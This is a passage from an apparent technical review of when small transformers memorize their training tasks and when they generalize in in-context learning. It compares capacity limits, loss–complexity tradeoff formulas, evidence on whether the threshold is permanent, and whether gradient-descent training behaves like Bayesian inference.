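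In a separate experiment, Raventós and colleagues drew the components of each task from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. The threshold of the 8-layer network stayed between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵. Explanations based only on the number of tasks or stored numbers predict this, although the experiment could not have detected a shift within that range.

| Change | Observed threshold | Storage limit | Compressed length | Learning speed |
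|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger weight decay, 8-layer network | Falls | Falls, by an unknown amount | No prediction | Depends on which circuit slows more |
| More layers or width, 4-layer network | Rises | Rises in proportion to the weights | Rises if the fitted β falls | Rises if memorizing speeds up |
| More width, 8-layer network | No visible change | Rises | No change if the fitted constants stay the same | Rises if memorizing speeds up |
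| Less width, 2-layer network | Falls slightly | Falls up to sixteenfold | Falls if the fitted β rises | Falls if memorizing slows down |
| Twice the dimension and context length | About doubles | Halves | Rises, by an amount that depends on the fit | Probably rises, with no calculation for regression |

The storage limit is the only explanation that predicts the sizes of effects as well as their directions. It correctly predicts the difference between the 4-layer and 8-layer networks, but it is wrong in the last three rows of the table.

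The other two tradeoff accounts explain little here. The free energy formula gives no numerical prediction because the local learning coefficient of a memorizing solution is unknown above the threshold. Cagnetta and Christensen's parameter count does not include network size or weight decay, so it predicts no change in the first four rows. That prediction is correct only for the wider 8-layer network.

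### A blurred list of tasks

A network with limited capacity might store every training task imprecisely instead of ceasing to memorize them. It would then do better on new tasks than exact dMMSE, because its prior would cover the gaps between the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested this idea with a smoothed memorizer, whose prior replaces each training task with a normal distribution of variance ε² centred on that task.

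With ε² = 0, the smoothed memorizer is dMMSE. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where the training tasks were 1 and −1, dMMSE estimated the weight as 0.96 and ridge estimated it as 0.4. Smoothing with ε² = 0.5 gives about 0.53, much closer to ridge. Too much smoothing makes the prior far wider than the true distribution of tasks, so an intermediate ε works best. Raventós and colleagues used simulations to choose the ε with the lowest error on new tasks.

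Even this optimally smoothed memorizer did worse on new tasks than the trained network at 2¹³ (8,192) tasks and above, a range that starts below the 8-layer network's threshold. Low-precision storage therefore does not explain how well the network generalizes. The test does not rule out other capacity shortages, since a network might keep only some of the tasks, or only the average and spread of all of them. In the latter case it would be doing something very close to ridge regression.

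Raventós and colleagues also compared the weights of 4-layer networks trained on finite lists of tasks with those of networks that saw a new task in every sequence. They averaged the weights of one network of each kind and measured how much the training loss rose. The loss rose very little when the list had about 2¹³ tasks or more. It rose a lot for shorter lists, which indicates that the two networks had reached different solutions. A network trained on a long list thus ends up near the solution of a network with no list to store, which would be surprising if the first network were memorizing its list and had run out of capacity.

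Wurgaft and colleagues also object that even if a lack of capacity prevented the network from memorizing, it would not explain why the network learns the solution that matches the distribution the tasks came from, rather than some other imperfect solution.

### Networks that cannot represent the memorizing predictor

In some simple models, the structure of the network rules out dMMSE however many weights it has. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, solved one of these models for linear regression. Linear attention leaves out the feed-forward layers and the exponential function that ordinary attention uses to turn comparisons into weights. Apart from a small term that depends on the average squared target, the model's estimate of the task is

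ŵ = A · (1/T) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

The sum runs over the T examples in the context. The average of yᵢxᵢ is already a noisy estimate of the weight vector, up to a constant factor. Training adjusts only the d × d matrix A, which is the same for every context.

No choice of A can reproduce dMMSE, whose task weights depend exponentially on the squared errors. But the model can still specialize in a cruder way if there are fewer tasks than dimensions. The task vectors then leave some directions unused, and A can discard the part of the estimate that lies in them. This removes noise for the training tasks but makes the estimate much less accurate for new ones. Once there are at least d randomly chosen tasks, they span all d dimensions, so there are no unused directions to discard.

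The ratio D/d therefore governs the transition. Lu and colleagues let the dimension go to infinity while keeping D/d, T/d and N/d² fixed, where N is the number of training sequences. They measured specialization as the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. For long contexts and plentiful data, this difference approaches

(1 − D/d) × (1 + cσ²/(1 + σ²)) if D < d, and 0 if D > d

where c is the ratio of N/d² to T/d. Without noise, the second factor is 1. In eight dimensions, the formula then gives a difference of 0.75 for two tasks, 0.25 for six and zero from eight upwards. (The formula assumes very many dimensions, so the small numbers are only illustrative.) These values are the average share of a new task's squared length that lies outside the span of the training tasks.

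With shorter contexts or less data, the sharp corner at D = d becomes a smooth decline, and the difference falls as 1/D for large D, but far more slowly for dMMSE. Parts of the derivation are not rigorous, but simulations agree closely with the formulas.

Lu and colleagues also trained full transformers and found that the number of tasks needed for generalization scaled with dimension as the theory predicts. Raventós and colleagues measured thresholds with the same scaling, at about 2,048 tasks per dimension in all three cases. The linear model predicts how the threshold grows, but it puts the transition at one task per dimension, which is about 2,000 times too low.

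In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) worked out the full course of training for a similar finite-size model. Along each independent direction in weight space, the weights approach their final value exponentially, at a rate set by how steeply the loss curves in that direction. With fewer training sequences than weights, the loss is flat in some directions, and the data do not constrain the weights along them.

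With ten dimensions and ten training sequences, the training loss fell almost to zero while the error on new tasks rose. With 100 sequences, the error on new tasks fell steadily. In the simplest version, which has d² weights (where d is the number of dimensions) and no weight decay, generalization became dominant when the number of sequences was somewhat above d², or 100.

This crossover concerns memorizing individual sequences rather than tasks that recur throughout training, because Bai and Huang gave every sequence its own task. In the theory of Lu and colleagues, the error peaks at the same scale, when N is close to d², separately from the transition at D = d.

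*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) extended the analysis to nonlinear tasks, in which the target is a curved function of one weighted sum of the inputs. It compared two learners with 32-dimensional inputs. One applies linear attention to the inputs and then learns a nonlinear output function, and has 32² = 1,024 attention weights. The other first converts each input into 559 fixed features, and has 559², or about 312,000, attention weights. The theory, which rests on a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, predicts that each learner's error peaks near the point where the number of training sequences equals its number of attention weights. Experiments confirmed both peaks.

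With 24 tasks and 1.2 million sequences, the larger learner had a lower error than the smaller one on training tasks (0.037 against 0.046) but a much higher error on new tasks (0.657 against 0.354). Its advantage on training tasks disappeared when the pool of tasks grew. Unused directions may explain this. A pool leaves some directions unused up to about 32 tasks in the smaller learner and about 559 in the larger one, so more features give a network more room to specialize only until the pool is large enough to use every direction.

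### Which kind of limit do transformers have?

If a threshold comes from limited expressive power, more data or longer training will not move it, because the network cannot represent the memorizing predictor. The network reaches the lowest loss it can, which is consistent with the training objective. If the threshold instead comes from a tradeoff between loss and complexity, the network could implement a predictor with lower loss, and enough additional evidence should eventually make it do so.

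Full transformers do not behave like linear attention near D = d. The main network of Carroll and colleagues came close to dMMSE with 128 tasks in eight dimensions, sixteen times the number at which linear attention can no longer specialize. It first approached ridge and later moved away from it, so it could approximate both solutions. A tradeoff or a difference in learning speed would produce this behaviour.

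Transformers may still reach an expressive limit at higher task counts. The best candidate for this limit is the upper threshold that Gibson and colleagues inferred for Markov chains, at roughly 5,000 to 7,000 chains. Their analysis suggests that above this threshold the network fails to store and retrieve any of the chains reliably, rather than memorizing a smaller set. They also found that a simplified version of the memorizing circuit can carry out the best general method in some architectures. A network trained on too many chains to memorize may therefore be able to generalize with the same circuit it would have used to memorize them.

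## Whether the threshold is permanent or moves with longer training

If a network can memorize its training tasks, all three tradeoff formulas imply that it will return to memorizing after enough training, however many tasks there are. A measured threshold would then apply only to the length of training used, and a longer run would give a higher one. Experiments have tested this, with conflicting results.

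### How far the threshold should move

In the Bayesian formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, the log odds of memorizing are γN^(1−α)ΔL minus a fixed complexity penalty. The loss gap ΔL is positive for any finite list of tasks, so with enough training the first term exceeds any penalty. This conclusion depends on α being below 1. The formula sums 1/n^α over the training steps, and if α were 1.5, that sum would never exceed 2.62, so some lists would be too long for a network ever to memorize.

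The free energy formula favours memorizing once n/ln n exceeds Δλ/ΔL. Since n/ln n grows without limit as n increases, Carroll and colleagues conclude that memorizing should always replace ridge eventually. Cagnetta and Christensen count parameters and put the threshold at about NT/V urns, which doubles whenever the amount of data doubles.

These formulas predict shifts large enough to measure. With four times as much data, the parameter-count formula predicts a threshold four times as high. In the worked example for the Bayesian formula, making the run four times as long raises the threshold from about 145 urns to about 300. Experimenters usually vary the number of tasks in powers of two, so the threshold should move by two steps under the first formula and about one under the second.

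### The evidence for a permanent threshold

Raventós and colleagues looked for such a shift in their 4-layer regression network, whose threshold lies between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. They extended training from 500,000 steps to 2 million, with 512 sequences per step. The longer run used about a billion sequences, eight times as many as their baseline, but the threshold did not move. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, fell to zero by the end of both runs, but its sum over all steps was four times as large in the longer run, so the extra steps were not negligible.

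They also tracked the network's distance to ridge on new tasks. With up to 2¹⁰ tasks, this distance fell to a minimum and then rose as the network moved towards dMMSE. The training step at which it reached the minimum grew roughly as D^0.47, where D is the number of tasks, so doubling D multiplied that step by about 1.4. With more than 2¹⁰ tasks, the distance kept falling until the end of the 2-million-step run.

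The break is much too large to be a small deviation from the power law. The law predicts that a network with 2¹² tasks will take less than twice as many steps to turn away from ridge as one with 2¹⁰ tasks. The shorter and longer runs showed the same pattern at each task count, which suggests that the network with 2¹⁰ tasks turned within 500,000 steps. The network with 2¹² tasks should therefore have turned before step 1 million, but it was still approaching ridge at step 2 million.

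A network that receives a new task in every sequence is a useful comparison because it has no fixed list of tasks to memorize. Networks trained on more tasks than the threshold had very similar learning curves to this network and finished about as close to ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues conclude that insufficient training alone does not explain the threshold, although they acknowledge that their runs were finite and used a falling learning rate.

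Their final piece of evidence is the weight comparison described in the discussion of capacity. When a network was trained on about 2¹³ tasks or more, averaging its weights with those of a network trained on unlimited tasks barely raised the training loss, which suggests that both networks lie in the same basin of the loss surface.

This is weaker evidence for permanence than the long runs are. The 4-layer network's threshold is about 2^11.5 tasks, yet a network trained on 2^12 tasks, which is above the threshold, does not share the basin. The measurements also come from the end of a 500,000-step run, and a network that would leave ridge later might share the basin until then. Repeating the comparison for a network trained on fewer tasks, when it is closest to ridge, would show whether this happens.

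### Moving towards both predictors at once

Wurgaft and colleagues reject the claim that networks above the threshold only move closer to the generalizing predictor. They cite the regression result described earlier, in which the relative distance rose at 256 and 512 tasks even though the networks were also getting closer to ridge.

A little geometry explains how both distances can fall. With squared differences, one can write

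distance to ridge = a²Δ + E

distance to dMMSE = (1 − a)²Δ + E

Here Δ is the squared difference between the two predictors, and a is how far the network has moved along the line from ridge (a = 0) to dMMSE (a = 1). E is the network's remaining error, which is unrelated to the choice between ridge and dMMSE. Substituting these expressions into the formula for relative distance cancels E and leaves exactly a.

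Suppose Δ is 1, and during training a rises from 0.1 to 0.2 while E falls from 0.25 to 0.10. The distance to ridge falls from 0.26 to 0.14, and the distance to dMMSE falls from 1.06 to 0.74. The network has moved towards memorizing, but anyone who measured only its distance to ridge would conclude that it was generalizing better.

Comparison with the network trained on unlimited tasks partly addresses this objection. That network has no memorizing predictor to move towards, so its distance to ridge estimates E. If a network trained on a finite list of tasks ends up equally close to ridge, its a²Δ must be small. But because a is squared, a = 0.1 adds only 1% of Δ to the distance. The comparison therefore rules out a large movement towards memorizing, but not a slow one that would become visible much later.

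Wurgaft and colleagues expect that every task count they examined would eventually lead to memorizing, but they are extrapolating from how the relative distance was growing. The dispute is about networks trained on several thousand tasks or more, and their two detailed examples are from a lower range where there is little disagreement. In the 4-layer network of Raventós and colleagues, predictions also moved away from those of ridge regression with 256 and 512 tasks.

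Raventós and colleagues measured how far their 8-layer network was from both predictors on training tasks, and Δ can be calculated from the predictors' formulas. Anyone with those measurements could therefore calculate how the relative distance changed with more data, without training another network.

### Longer runs with a falling learning rate

Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks for longer in their urn experiments to bring about a switch with longer lists of urns. They trained for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million steps with 512, and both networks switched to memorizing. These runs contained 128 million and 640 million sequences, 20 and 100 times as many as a standard run.

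They annealed (gradually lowered) the learning rate in proportion to the inverse square root of the step number, so a hundredfold increase in steps made the updates ten times smaller. This schedule never stops training completely, unlike one that ends at zero.

At a constant learning rate, the relative distance levels off early, which is also a problem for the Bayesian formula. If it levels off below 0.5, the network never switches, and the threshold is permanent for that training procedure.

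Wurgaft and colleagues took the idea of annealing from Stuart Geman and Donald Geman's work on Gibbs sampling, a random search method with an adjustable "temperature". Lowering the temperature slowly makes the search more likely to settle on the best solution. A high learning rate may similarly keep a network's weights from settling into the memorizing solution, though Wurgaft and colleagues call the parallel very rough.

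In regression, annealing brought the network close to the predicted curve when the learning rate rose to its peak over 500 steps, but not when it rose over 5,000. Some networks that followed the curve in a short run levelled off in a longer one. Even in the urn experiment, progress towards memorizing slowed late in training, and the last two measured switching times differed from the formula's predictions. The formula is therefore least reliable at long training times, which matter most for deciding whether the threshold is permanent.

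Annealing does not explain the difference between the studies either. Raventós and colleagues also lowered the learning rate, but their networks above the threshold did not switch. Cagnetta and Christensen kept the learning rate constant after the first eight steps, and the loss of their carefully tuned networks still fell to that of the memorizing predictor. The early levelling off may therefore come from a poorly matched training procedure rather than from the constant learning rate.

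### Four reasons why the switch might stop

Carroll and colleagues face the same puzzle with their networks, which were close to ridge regression at the end of training when trained on 362 or more tasks. They consider four explanations but do not settle on one.

**Limited capacity.** The network may be unable to approximate dMMSE well enough to beat ridge when there are more than about 256 tasks. The smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, which gives this idea some support, but, as discussed earlier, the drop was too small for a shortage of storage to be the likely explanation.

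Too little training does not seem to explain why the network with 256 tasks, near the threshold, finished between the two predictors. Networks trained on more tasks took longer to reach their best performance on new tasks, so those with many tasks might need longer training. But this network reached its best at step 29,700 of 150,000, while the learning rate was still rising. The learning rates up to that step added up to only 7% of their eventual total, so the network had ample time left to move to dMMSE.

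The networks just above the threshold are harder to interpret. Those with 362, 512 and 724 tasks did best on new tasks at steps 28,300, 34,400 and 39,900 respectively, then trained for at least another 110,000 steps without improving. They may have been drifting slowly towards memorizing, as Wurgaft and colleagues would expect, or their loss may have fluctuated around a constant level. The network with 1,024 tasks did best at step 145,300, close to the end of the run.

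A network may lose plasticity, becoming less able to change as training goes on. The estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) of all the networks fell late in training. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues earlier saw a similar fall in a smaller regression transformer, in which many weights collapsed to zero and computation became concentrated in fewer dimensions. As the number of tasks rises, networks turn away from ridge later, and near the threshold this turn begins to overlap with the fall in LLC. If the collapse prevents networks from turning away from ridge, longer training will not help them do so, but preventing the collapse might. The evidence so far is a rough coincidence in timing, which Carroll and colleagues describe as preliminary.

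The free energy formula may fail because it describes a Bayesian posterior, while the networks learn by gradient descent. No experiment isolates this explanation, but the size of the formula's error makes it plausible. In the earlier calculation for 362 tasks, the gain in fit from memorizing was about 70 times the largest possible complexity penalty, which is too large a gap to result from an error in the estimated LLC. However, the calculation assumes that the network can represent dMMSE, so it does not rule out limited capacity as the cause.

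### When the return to memorizing is inevitable

Cagnetta and Christensen argue that a return to memorizing is inevitable as the training set grows, unless something limits the number of parameters or the training budget. The theoretical argument is that no predictor has a lower loss on the training urns than the memorizing one, so a sufficiently flexible learner that keeps lowering its loss must eventually reach that predictor.

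In Cagnetta and Christensen's October 2026 experiments, one-layer transformers returned to memorizing once the training set was large enough. But the experiments largely removed both limits. Cagnetta and Christensen used wider models for longer lists of urns, and they continued training until the best result came well before the end of the run or doubling the run's length made almost no difference. Each point on the learning curves comes from separate networks trained on a data set of that size, so the curves do not follow one network as it trains for longer.

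The result is therefore compatible with a permanent threshold in a network of fixed size, such as the upper threshold that Gibson and colleagues inferred for Markov chains. It is also compatible with the 2-million-step runs of Raventós and colleagues, which kept the network's size and the training budget fixed. But the result makes it less likely that transformers trained by ordinary gradient methods have a general tendency to stay with the simpler predictor even when they have enough data, capacity and tuning.

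### Different growth laws for different quantities

The studies report very different rates at which the return to memorizing slows down as tasks are added.

| Quantity | Study and setting | Growth with the number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Step of closest approach to ridge | Raventós and colleagues, regression | D^0.47 up to 2¹⁰ tasks, then no turn within 2 million steps |
| Step of lowest loss on new tasks | Carroll and colleagues, regression | Roughly D^0.7 from 16 to 724 tasks, then a jump to near the end of training |
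| Step at which the network is equally close to both predictors | Wurgaft and colleagues, urns | Faster than D |
| Size of the training set at which memorizing takes over | Cagnetta and Christensen, urns | Proportional to D |

The exponent of 0.7 roughly summarizes the measurements by Carroll and colleagues. The training step with the lowest loss rose about 16-fold, from 2,570 to 39,900, while the number of tasks rose 45-fold. The increase was uneven, with the step almost tripling between 46 and 64 tasks.

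These rates are compatible because they describe different events. The network is closest to ridge when movement towards dMMSE begins to add more to the distance than the falling error E removes, which can happen while a is still small. The network is equally far from ridge and dMMSE only once a reaches 0.5, which normally happens later. If extra tasks slow the movement between these two points, the time of closest approach can grow as D^0.47 while the switching time grows faster than D in the same network.

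The size of the training set does not measure training time. For 512 urns with eight colours and 128 draws per sequence, Cagnetta and Christensen's formula gives 512 × 8/128 = 32 sequences. Wurgaft and colleagues' network processed twice that number in its first training step, but switched only later, during a run of 640 million sequences. It had enough data almost immediately, so its switching time reflects how slowly it learned from that data.

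Training time can be measured in steps or in sequences. Raventós and colleagues found that, within a reasonable range, the final behaviour of their 8-layer network depended on the total number of sequences and not separately on batch size or steps. They got the same results from 250,000 steps with 512 sequences per step, 500,000 with 256 and 1 million with 128. Comparisons between studies should therefore measure training time in sequences where possible.

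The learning-rate schedule can also change the exponent. Carroll and colleagues increased the learning rate linearly for the first 50,000 steps, and every turning point up to 724 tasks fell within that period. During a linear increase, the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far grows with the square of the step number. If training is measured by that sum, which roughly indicates how far the weights could have moved, D^0.7 becomes about D^1.4. Raventós and colleagues increased theirs for 250,000 steps. If their turning points also fell within that period, D^0.47 becomes D^0.94, which is nearly proportional to D.

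The three formulas conflict with the break because none contains a finite number of tasks at which the time to memorize suddenly becomes infinite. The switching time of Wurgaft and colleagues can approach infinity if the two predictors nearly coincide, but the predictors still differ greatly where the break occurs. With 2¹² tasks in the problem of Raventós and colleagues, memorizing has an advantage of at least 7 nats per sequence. The formulas could still be right if one or two doublings of D raise the switching time from well within the training run to far beyond it, which would look the same as a permanent threshold in a finite experiment.

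### An experiment that could decide

Testing this by training for longer may be impractical. If the number of steps required kept growing fivefold with each doubling of the number of urns, as it did between the runs with 256 and 512 urns, 4,096 urns would take more than a billion steps. A run that ended without a switch would also settle little, because supporters of a tradeoff could always say it was too short.

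A more informative experiment would start from the memorizing solution. One could first train a network to imitate dMMSE's outputs for a task list well above the threshold, such as 2¹³ tasks in the 4-layer network, then train it normally on the same tasks while recording the relative distance and both absolute distances. Because the learning rate matters, the second stage should include both constant and slowly falling schedules.

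If the network could not imitate dMMSE well enough to beat ridge on the training tasks, the likely explanation would be limited capacity. If it could, and it kept memorizing during ordinary training, the memorizing solution would be available and stable. Networks that start from random weights would then fail to reach it because they need more time or have lost plasticity. Restarting those networks from a point before their weights collapse, and preventing the collapse, could show whether time or lost plasticity is responsible.

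The network might instead return to ridge even though doing so raised its training loss. This would be strong evidence for a permanent threshold. It would also contradict all three formulas, because the evidence for memorizing should only grow as training continues.

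## Whether training behaves like Bayesian inference

The posterior-odds and free energy formulas describe a learner that weighs solutions by Bayes' rule, but networks learn by gradient descent. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, partly because they use "Bayesian" for two processes, either of which could be Bayesian without the other. A trained network with fixed weights may be Bayesian if it starts from a prior over tasks and updates it with each example in the prompt. Training may also be Bayesian, if it moves the network from one predictor to another as the posterior odds change.

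### The dispute over "non-Bayesian"

Raventós and colleagues tested a theory by Sang Michael Xie and colleagues that a network learns a prior over the tasks in its training data and uses the prompt to infer which one applies. If so, a network trained on a finite list of regression tasks should behave like dMMSE, however long the list. Above the threshold it did not, so Raventós and colleagues called it non-Bayesian with respect to the training tasks. But ridge regression is also a Bayesian predictor, with a normal prior over tasks, so their result shows that the network's prior differs from its list of training tasks, not that it lacks a prior.

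Wurgaft and colleagues reply that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. A learner with a strong enough preference for simple predictors can be right to choose the general method even when memorizing gives a lower training loss. They cautiously conclude that networks are approximately Bayesian, assuming that they are biased towards simplicity and use evidence inefficiently.

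The preference for simplicity is not enough on its own, because an ideal learner that gave the evidence full weight would memorize far sooner than real networks do, as in the urn experiments. With 32,768 regression tasks, stored at 32 bits per number, it would switch to memorizing within about 1.2 million sequences, less than 1% of the baseline run of Raventós and colleagues. The general method is therefore the better choice for the whole run only if the learner also discounts the evidence heavily.

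Statisticians sometimes discount evidence by using a fractional posterior, which raises the likelihood to a fixed power below one. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use fractional posteriors as a looser standard for judging language models. The discount in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula instead grows during training, so later sequences count for less than earlier ones. Bayes' rule gives independent sequences equal weight regardless of order, so the networks in that study are Bayesian only in a looser sense.

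Carroll and colleagues suggest that the training process may depart from Bayesian inference. They propose that networks develop according to an unknown principle, which they call dynamic internal model selection. It would depend mainly on loss and the local learning coefficient (LLC), as the free energy formula does, but the exact rule could differ. Such a difference is one of their possible explanations for why networks trained on many tasks never leave the ridge solution.

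These positions are largely compatible. A network trained above the threshold can make predictions from its prompts much as a Bayesian with a Gaussian prior would, although that prior does not match its training tasks. A preference for simplicity can help explain how the network acquired the prior, even if gradient descent follows Bayes' rule only loosely. The earlier disagreement remains over whether these networks would eventually memorize their training tasks with more training.

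### Why gradient descent might follow a posterior

Training may resemble Bayesian inference because each step of gradient descent uses a small random batch of data, which adds noise. Gradient descent does not calculate the probability of any solution.

With a constant learning rate, the weights move towards a minimum of the loss and then fluctuate around it. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that, with suitable settings, the distribution of the fluctuating weights approximates a Bayesian posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives conditions for a closer match. If the gradient noise were equally strong in every direction and did not change as the weights moved, gradient descent would behave like Langevin dynamics, the method used to estimate the LLC. The noise would set a "temperature", with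 a temperature of 1 giving the posterior. At higher temperatures, differences in loss matter less, which might be one source of the discount on evidence.

Real gradient noise doesn't necessarily meet these conditions. Even if it did, the weights would have to move freely between the memorizing and generalizing solutions, which may be far apart. A training run can end long before that happens.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested whether training behaves like Bayesian inference. They trained the same network between 10,000 and a million times from different random starting weights, usually stopping as soon as it classified every training example correctly. They then recorded how each trained network labelled a small test set and counted how often each complete set of labels occurred.

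For comparison, they estimated how probable each set of labels would be if one drew weights at random and kept only those that fitted the training data. Drawing such weights directly would take far too long, so they used Gaussian processes, which give the exact answer for infinitely wide networks and an approximation for finite ones.

In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 training images and 100 test images. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images as odd or even, but only a few tens of them accounted for 90% of the probability, and they were the same for trained networks and Bayesian samples. A labelling's probability under training was typically within a factor of ten of its probability under Bayesian sampling. The average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples.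 Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations between the two probabilities on clothing images and film reviews, and with several other optimizers.

Mingard and colleagues conclude that most of the preference for simple functions is already present in an untrained network, with the optimizer making a smaller difference. This supports the assumption of a simplicity bias, but it does not test how training weighs simplicity against fit, because all the functions they compared fitted the training data perfectly and there was no loss gap. Most runs also stopped too early for transience to appear. The experiments involved only two-way classification and no transformers. Mingard and colleagues note that Wenzel and colleagues found larger differences when sampling finite-width networks instead of using Gaussian processes.

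### When the posterior switches but training does not

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares training with a posterior in a case that does involve a tradeoff. The network compresses six input features into two numbers and then reconstructs the features. Each feature's two weights give a point in a plane, and in the main solutions these points form regular polygons.

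The five-sided solution, in which the network ignores one feature, has a loss of 0.0687 and an LLC of 7. The six-sided solution has a lower loss of 0.0482 but a higher LLC of 8.5. Representing the sixth feature fixes two weights and one bias that are free in the five-sided solution, and each adds one half to the LLC.

Chen and colleagues derived these values mathematically. The free energy formula then predicted that the posterior would switch from five sides to six at about 600 data points. When they sampled the posterior directly, the switch occurred between 600 and 700. This is good evidence that the formula describes Bayesian inference in this network.

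Gradient descent behaved similarly in some respects. On a fixed set of 1,000 data points, training paused at the loss levels of the polygon solutions and related ones, and each drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated LLC. But Chen and colleagues never saw a network move from the five-sided solution to the six-sided one, although the six-sided solution has more posterior probability at this sample size. They suggest that such a move may be possible but very unlikely at any given step.

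The size of the data set stayed the same while the networks moved through these solutions, so training time played the role that the number of samples plays in the free energy formula. The formula gives no way to convert training time into a number of samples, which makes it hard to use the formula to predict when a network will leave the ridge solution.

Chen and colleagues propose that every switch during training corresponds to a switch in the posterior. Their analysis supports this for most of the switches they observed and is inconclusive for two. They do not propose that every switch in the posterior produces one in training, because the two solutions may be too far apart, or the barrier between them too high, for gradient descent to move from one to the other. A network could therefore stay with ridge permanently even if the posterior favoured memorizing.

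The gradient experiment by Gibson and colleagues is stronger evidence that training is not literally Bayesian, because weakening some of the gradients moved the task-diversity threshold, even though it could not have changed the posterior.

### Can an adjustable prior fit any result?

One objection is that almost any choice between two predictors looks optimal under some prior. Whether a network generalizes or memorizes, the result can be explained by assuming a stronger or weaker prior preference for simplicity. The objection is especially serious for a formula with adjustable exponents.

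In the earlier urn example, with α and β both at 0.5 and a run of 100,000 steps, the threshold is 64 urns if γ is about 4.7 and 1,024 urns if γ is about 66. Some value of γ will always reproduce a single measured threshold, so one measurement is no evidence for the formula.

Wurgaft and colleagues can reply that they used only three constants to match each whole map, including points left out of the fitting, and that switching times in their longer urn runs grew broadly as predicted. But each map had its own constants, and the fivefold correction for copying in three of the maps is the kind of later adjustment that the objection is about.

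As long as α is below 1, no choice of constants lets the formula produce a permanent threshold or a network that settles partway between the two predictors. The early levelling off that Wurgaft and colleagues observed is therefore evidence against the formula.

These replies make a good case for the formula as a compact description of behaviour, but they do not establish that its exponents measure a prior, because the exponents and the prior are both inferred from the same behaviour. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by deriving the LLCs before sampling the posterior, and Mingard and colleagues avoided it by estimating probabilities without training the networks. In a comparable test for task diversity, researchers would determine the penalty on memorizing before measuring the threshold.

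### Testing how language models read a prompt

Falck and colleagues tested only the claim about how trained networks process prompts. Their test applies to exchangeable data, whose order carries no information, such as draws from an urn. If a Bayesian predictor generates further draws from its own predictions and adds them to its data, its forecast should stay the same on average, because the generated draws contain no new information. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

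The add-one rule has this property. After four reds and one blue, it gives red a probability of 5/7. Another red would raise this to 6/8, and another blue would lower it to 5/8. Weighted by the current probabilities of red and blue, these two values average 5/7. The memorizing predictor has the property too, so the test cannot show which of the two a network uses.

A fixed mixture of the two generally fails this test. In the earlier example with two training urns, a mixture that gives equal weight to the memorizing predictor and the add-one rule predicts red with probability 0.657, but its average prediction after one imagined draw is 0.653. A fully Bayesian mixture would pass because it would also update the weights on the two predictors. A network that followed Wurgaft and colleagues' formula could therefore weigh solutions in a roughly Bayesian way during training and still violate Bayes'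 rule slightly when reading a prompt.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. In one experiment, they gave the models 50 simulated coin tosses and had them generate 25 or 100 more. With 25, most results agreed with a Bayesian reference model, although GPT-4 deviated in some cases. Deviations were more common with 100. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when the data were numbers drawn from a normal distribution. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test with written descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

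Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Long sequences are weaker evidence for this than short ones because occasional lapses accumulate, so they limited the length of their sequences. A model with a 1% chance of a lapse at each step has a 22% chance of at least one in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. A language model may also reasonably expect order to matter, as it does in most text, and a Bayesian with that expectation could fail the test.

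These results come from models available by early 2024. They provide no evidence about whether training weighs solutions in a Bayesian way, because a non-Bayesian training process could produce a network that interprets prompts in a perfectly Bayesian way.

### From synthetic tasks to natural language

The thresholds discussed so far come from small transformers trained on synthetic tasks. Raventós and colleagues suggest that, if a moderate number of tasks is enough in language too, models may be able to solve many tasks that are very different from their training text. Their regression results also imply that adding data without adding new kinds of tasks could make a model worse at unfamiliar tasks. Both ideas depend on whether language has a comparable threshold.

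Some related effects appear in language models. The fine-tuning experiment with Gemini Nano showed that a language model can start to rely on memorized facts over its prompt, but the experiment did not vary the number of tasks to find a threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that a tradeoff between loss and complexity may also explain a result from Tian Qin and colleagues, in which the diversity and complexity of the training data determined whether a language model learned a grammar or a collection of shortcuts. Carroll and colleagues cite studies that used the LLC to detect when circuits form in small language models.

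Measuring a threshold requires counting tasks, and Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks. Translating from French could count as one task, or as hundreds if legal contracts, poems and recipes are each counted separately, so D could differ by orders of magnitude for the same text.

Tasks in natural text also overlap and occur at very different rates, so a language model might have many thresholds, as Chan and colleagues' networks did for common and rare classes. Researchers don't know of any distribution from which the tasks came, so they cannot write down the generalizing predictor or calculate the loss gap and relative distance as they do for urns.

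The instructions used to fine-tune language models are easier to count, but Raventós and colleagues point out that they are expensive to produce and cover only a few domains. Counting them would also miss any tasks the model had already learned from ordinary text.
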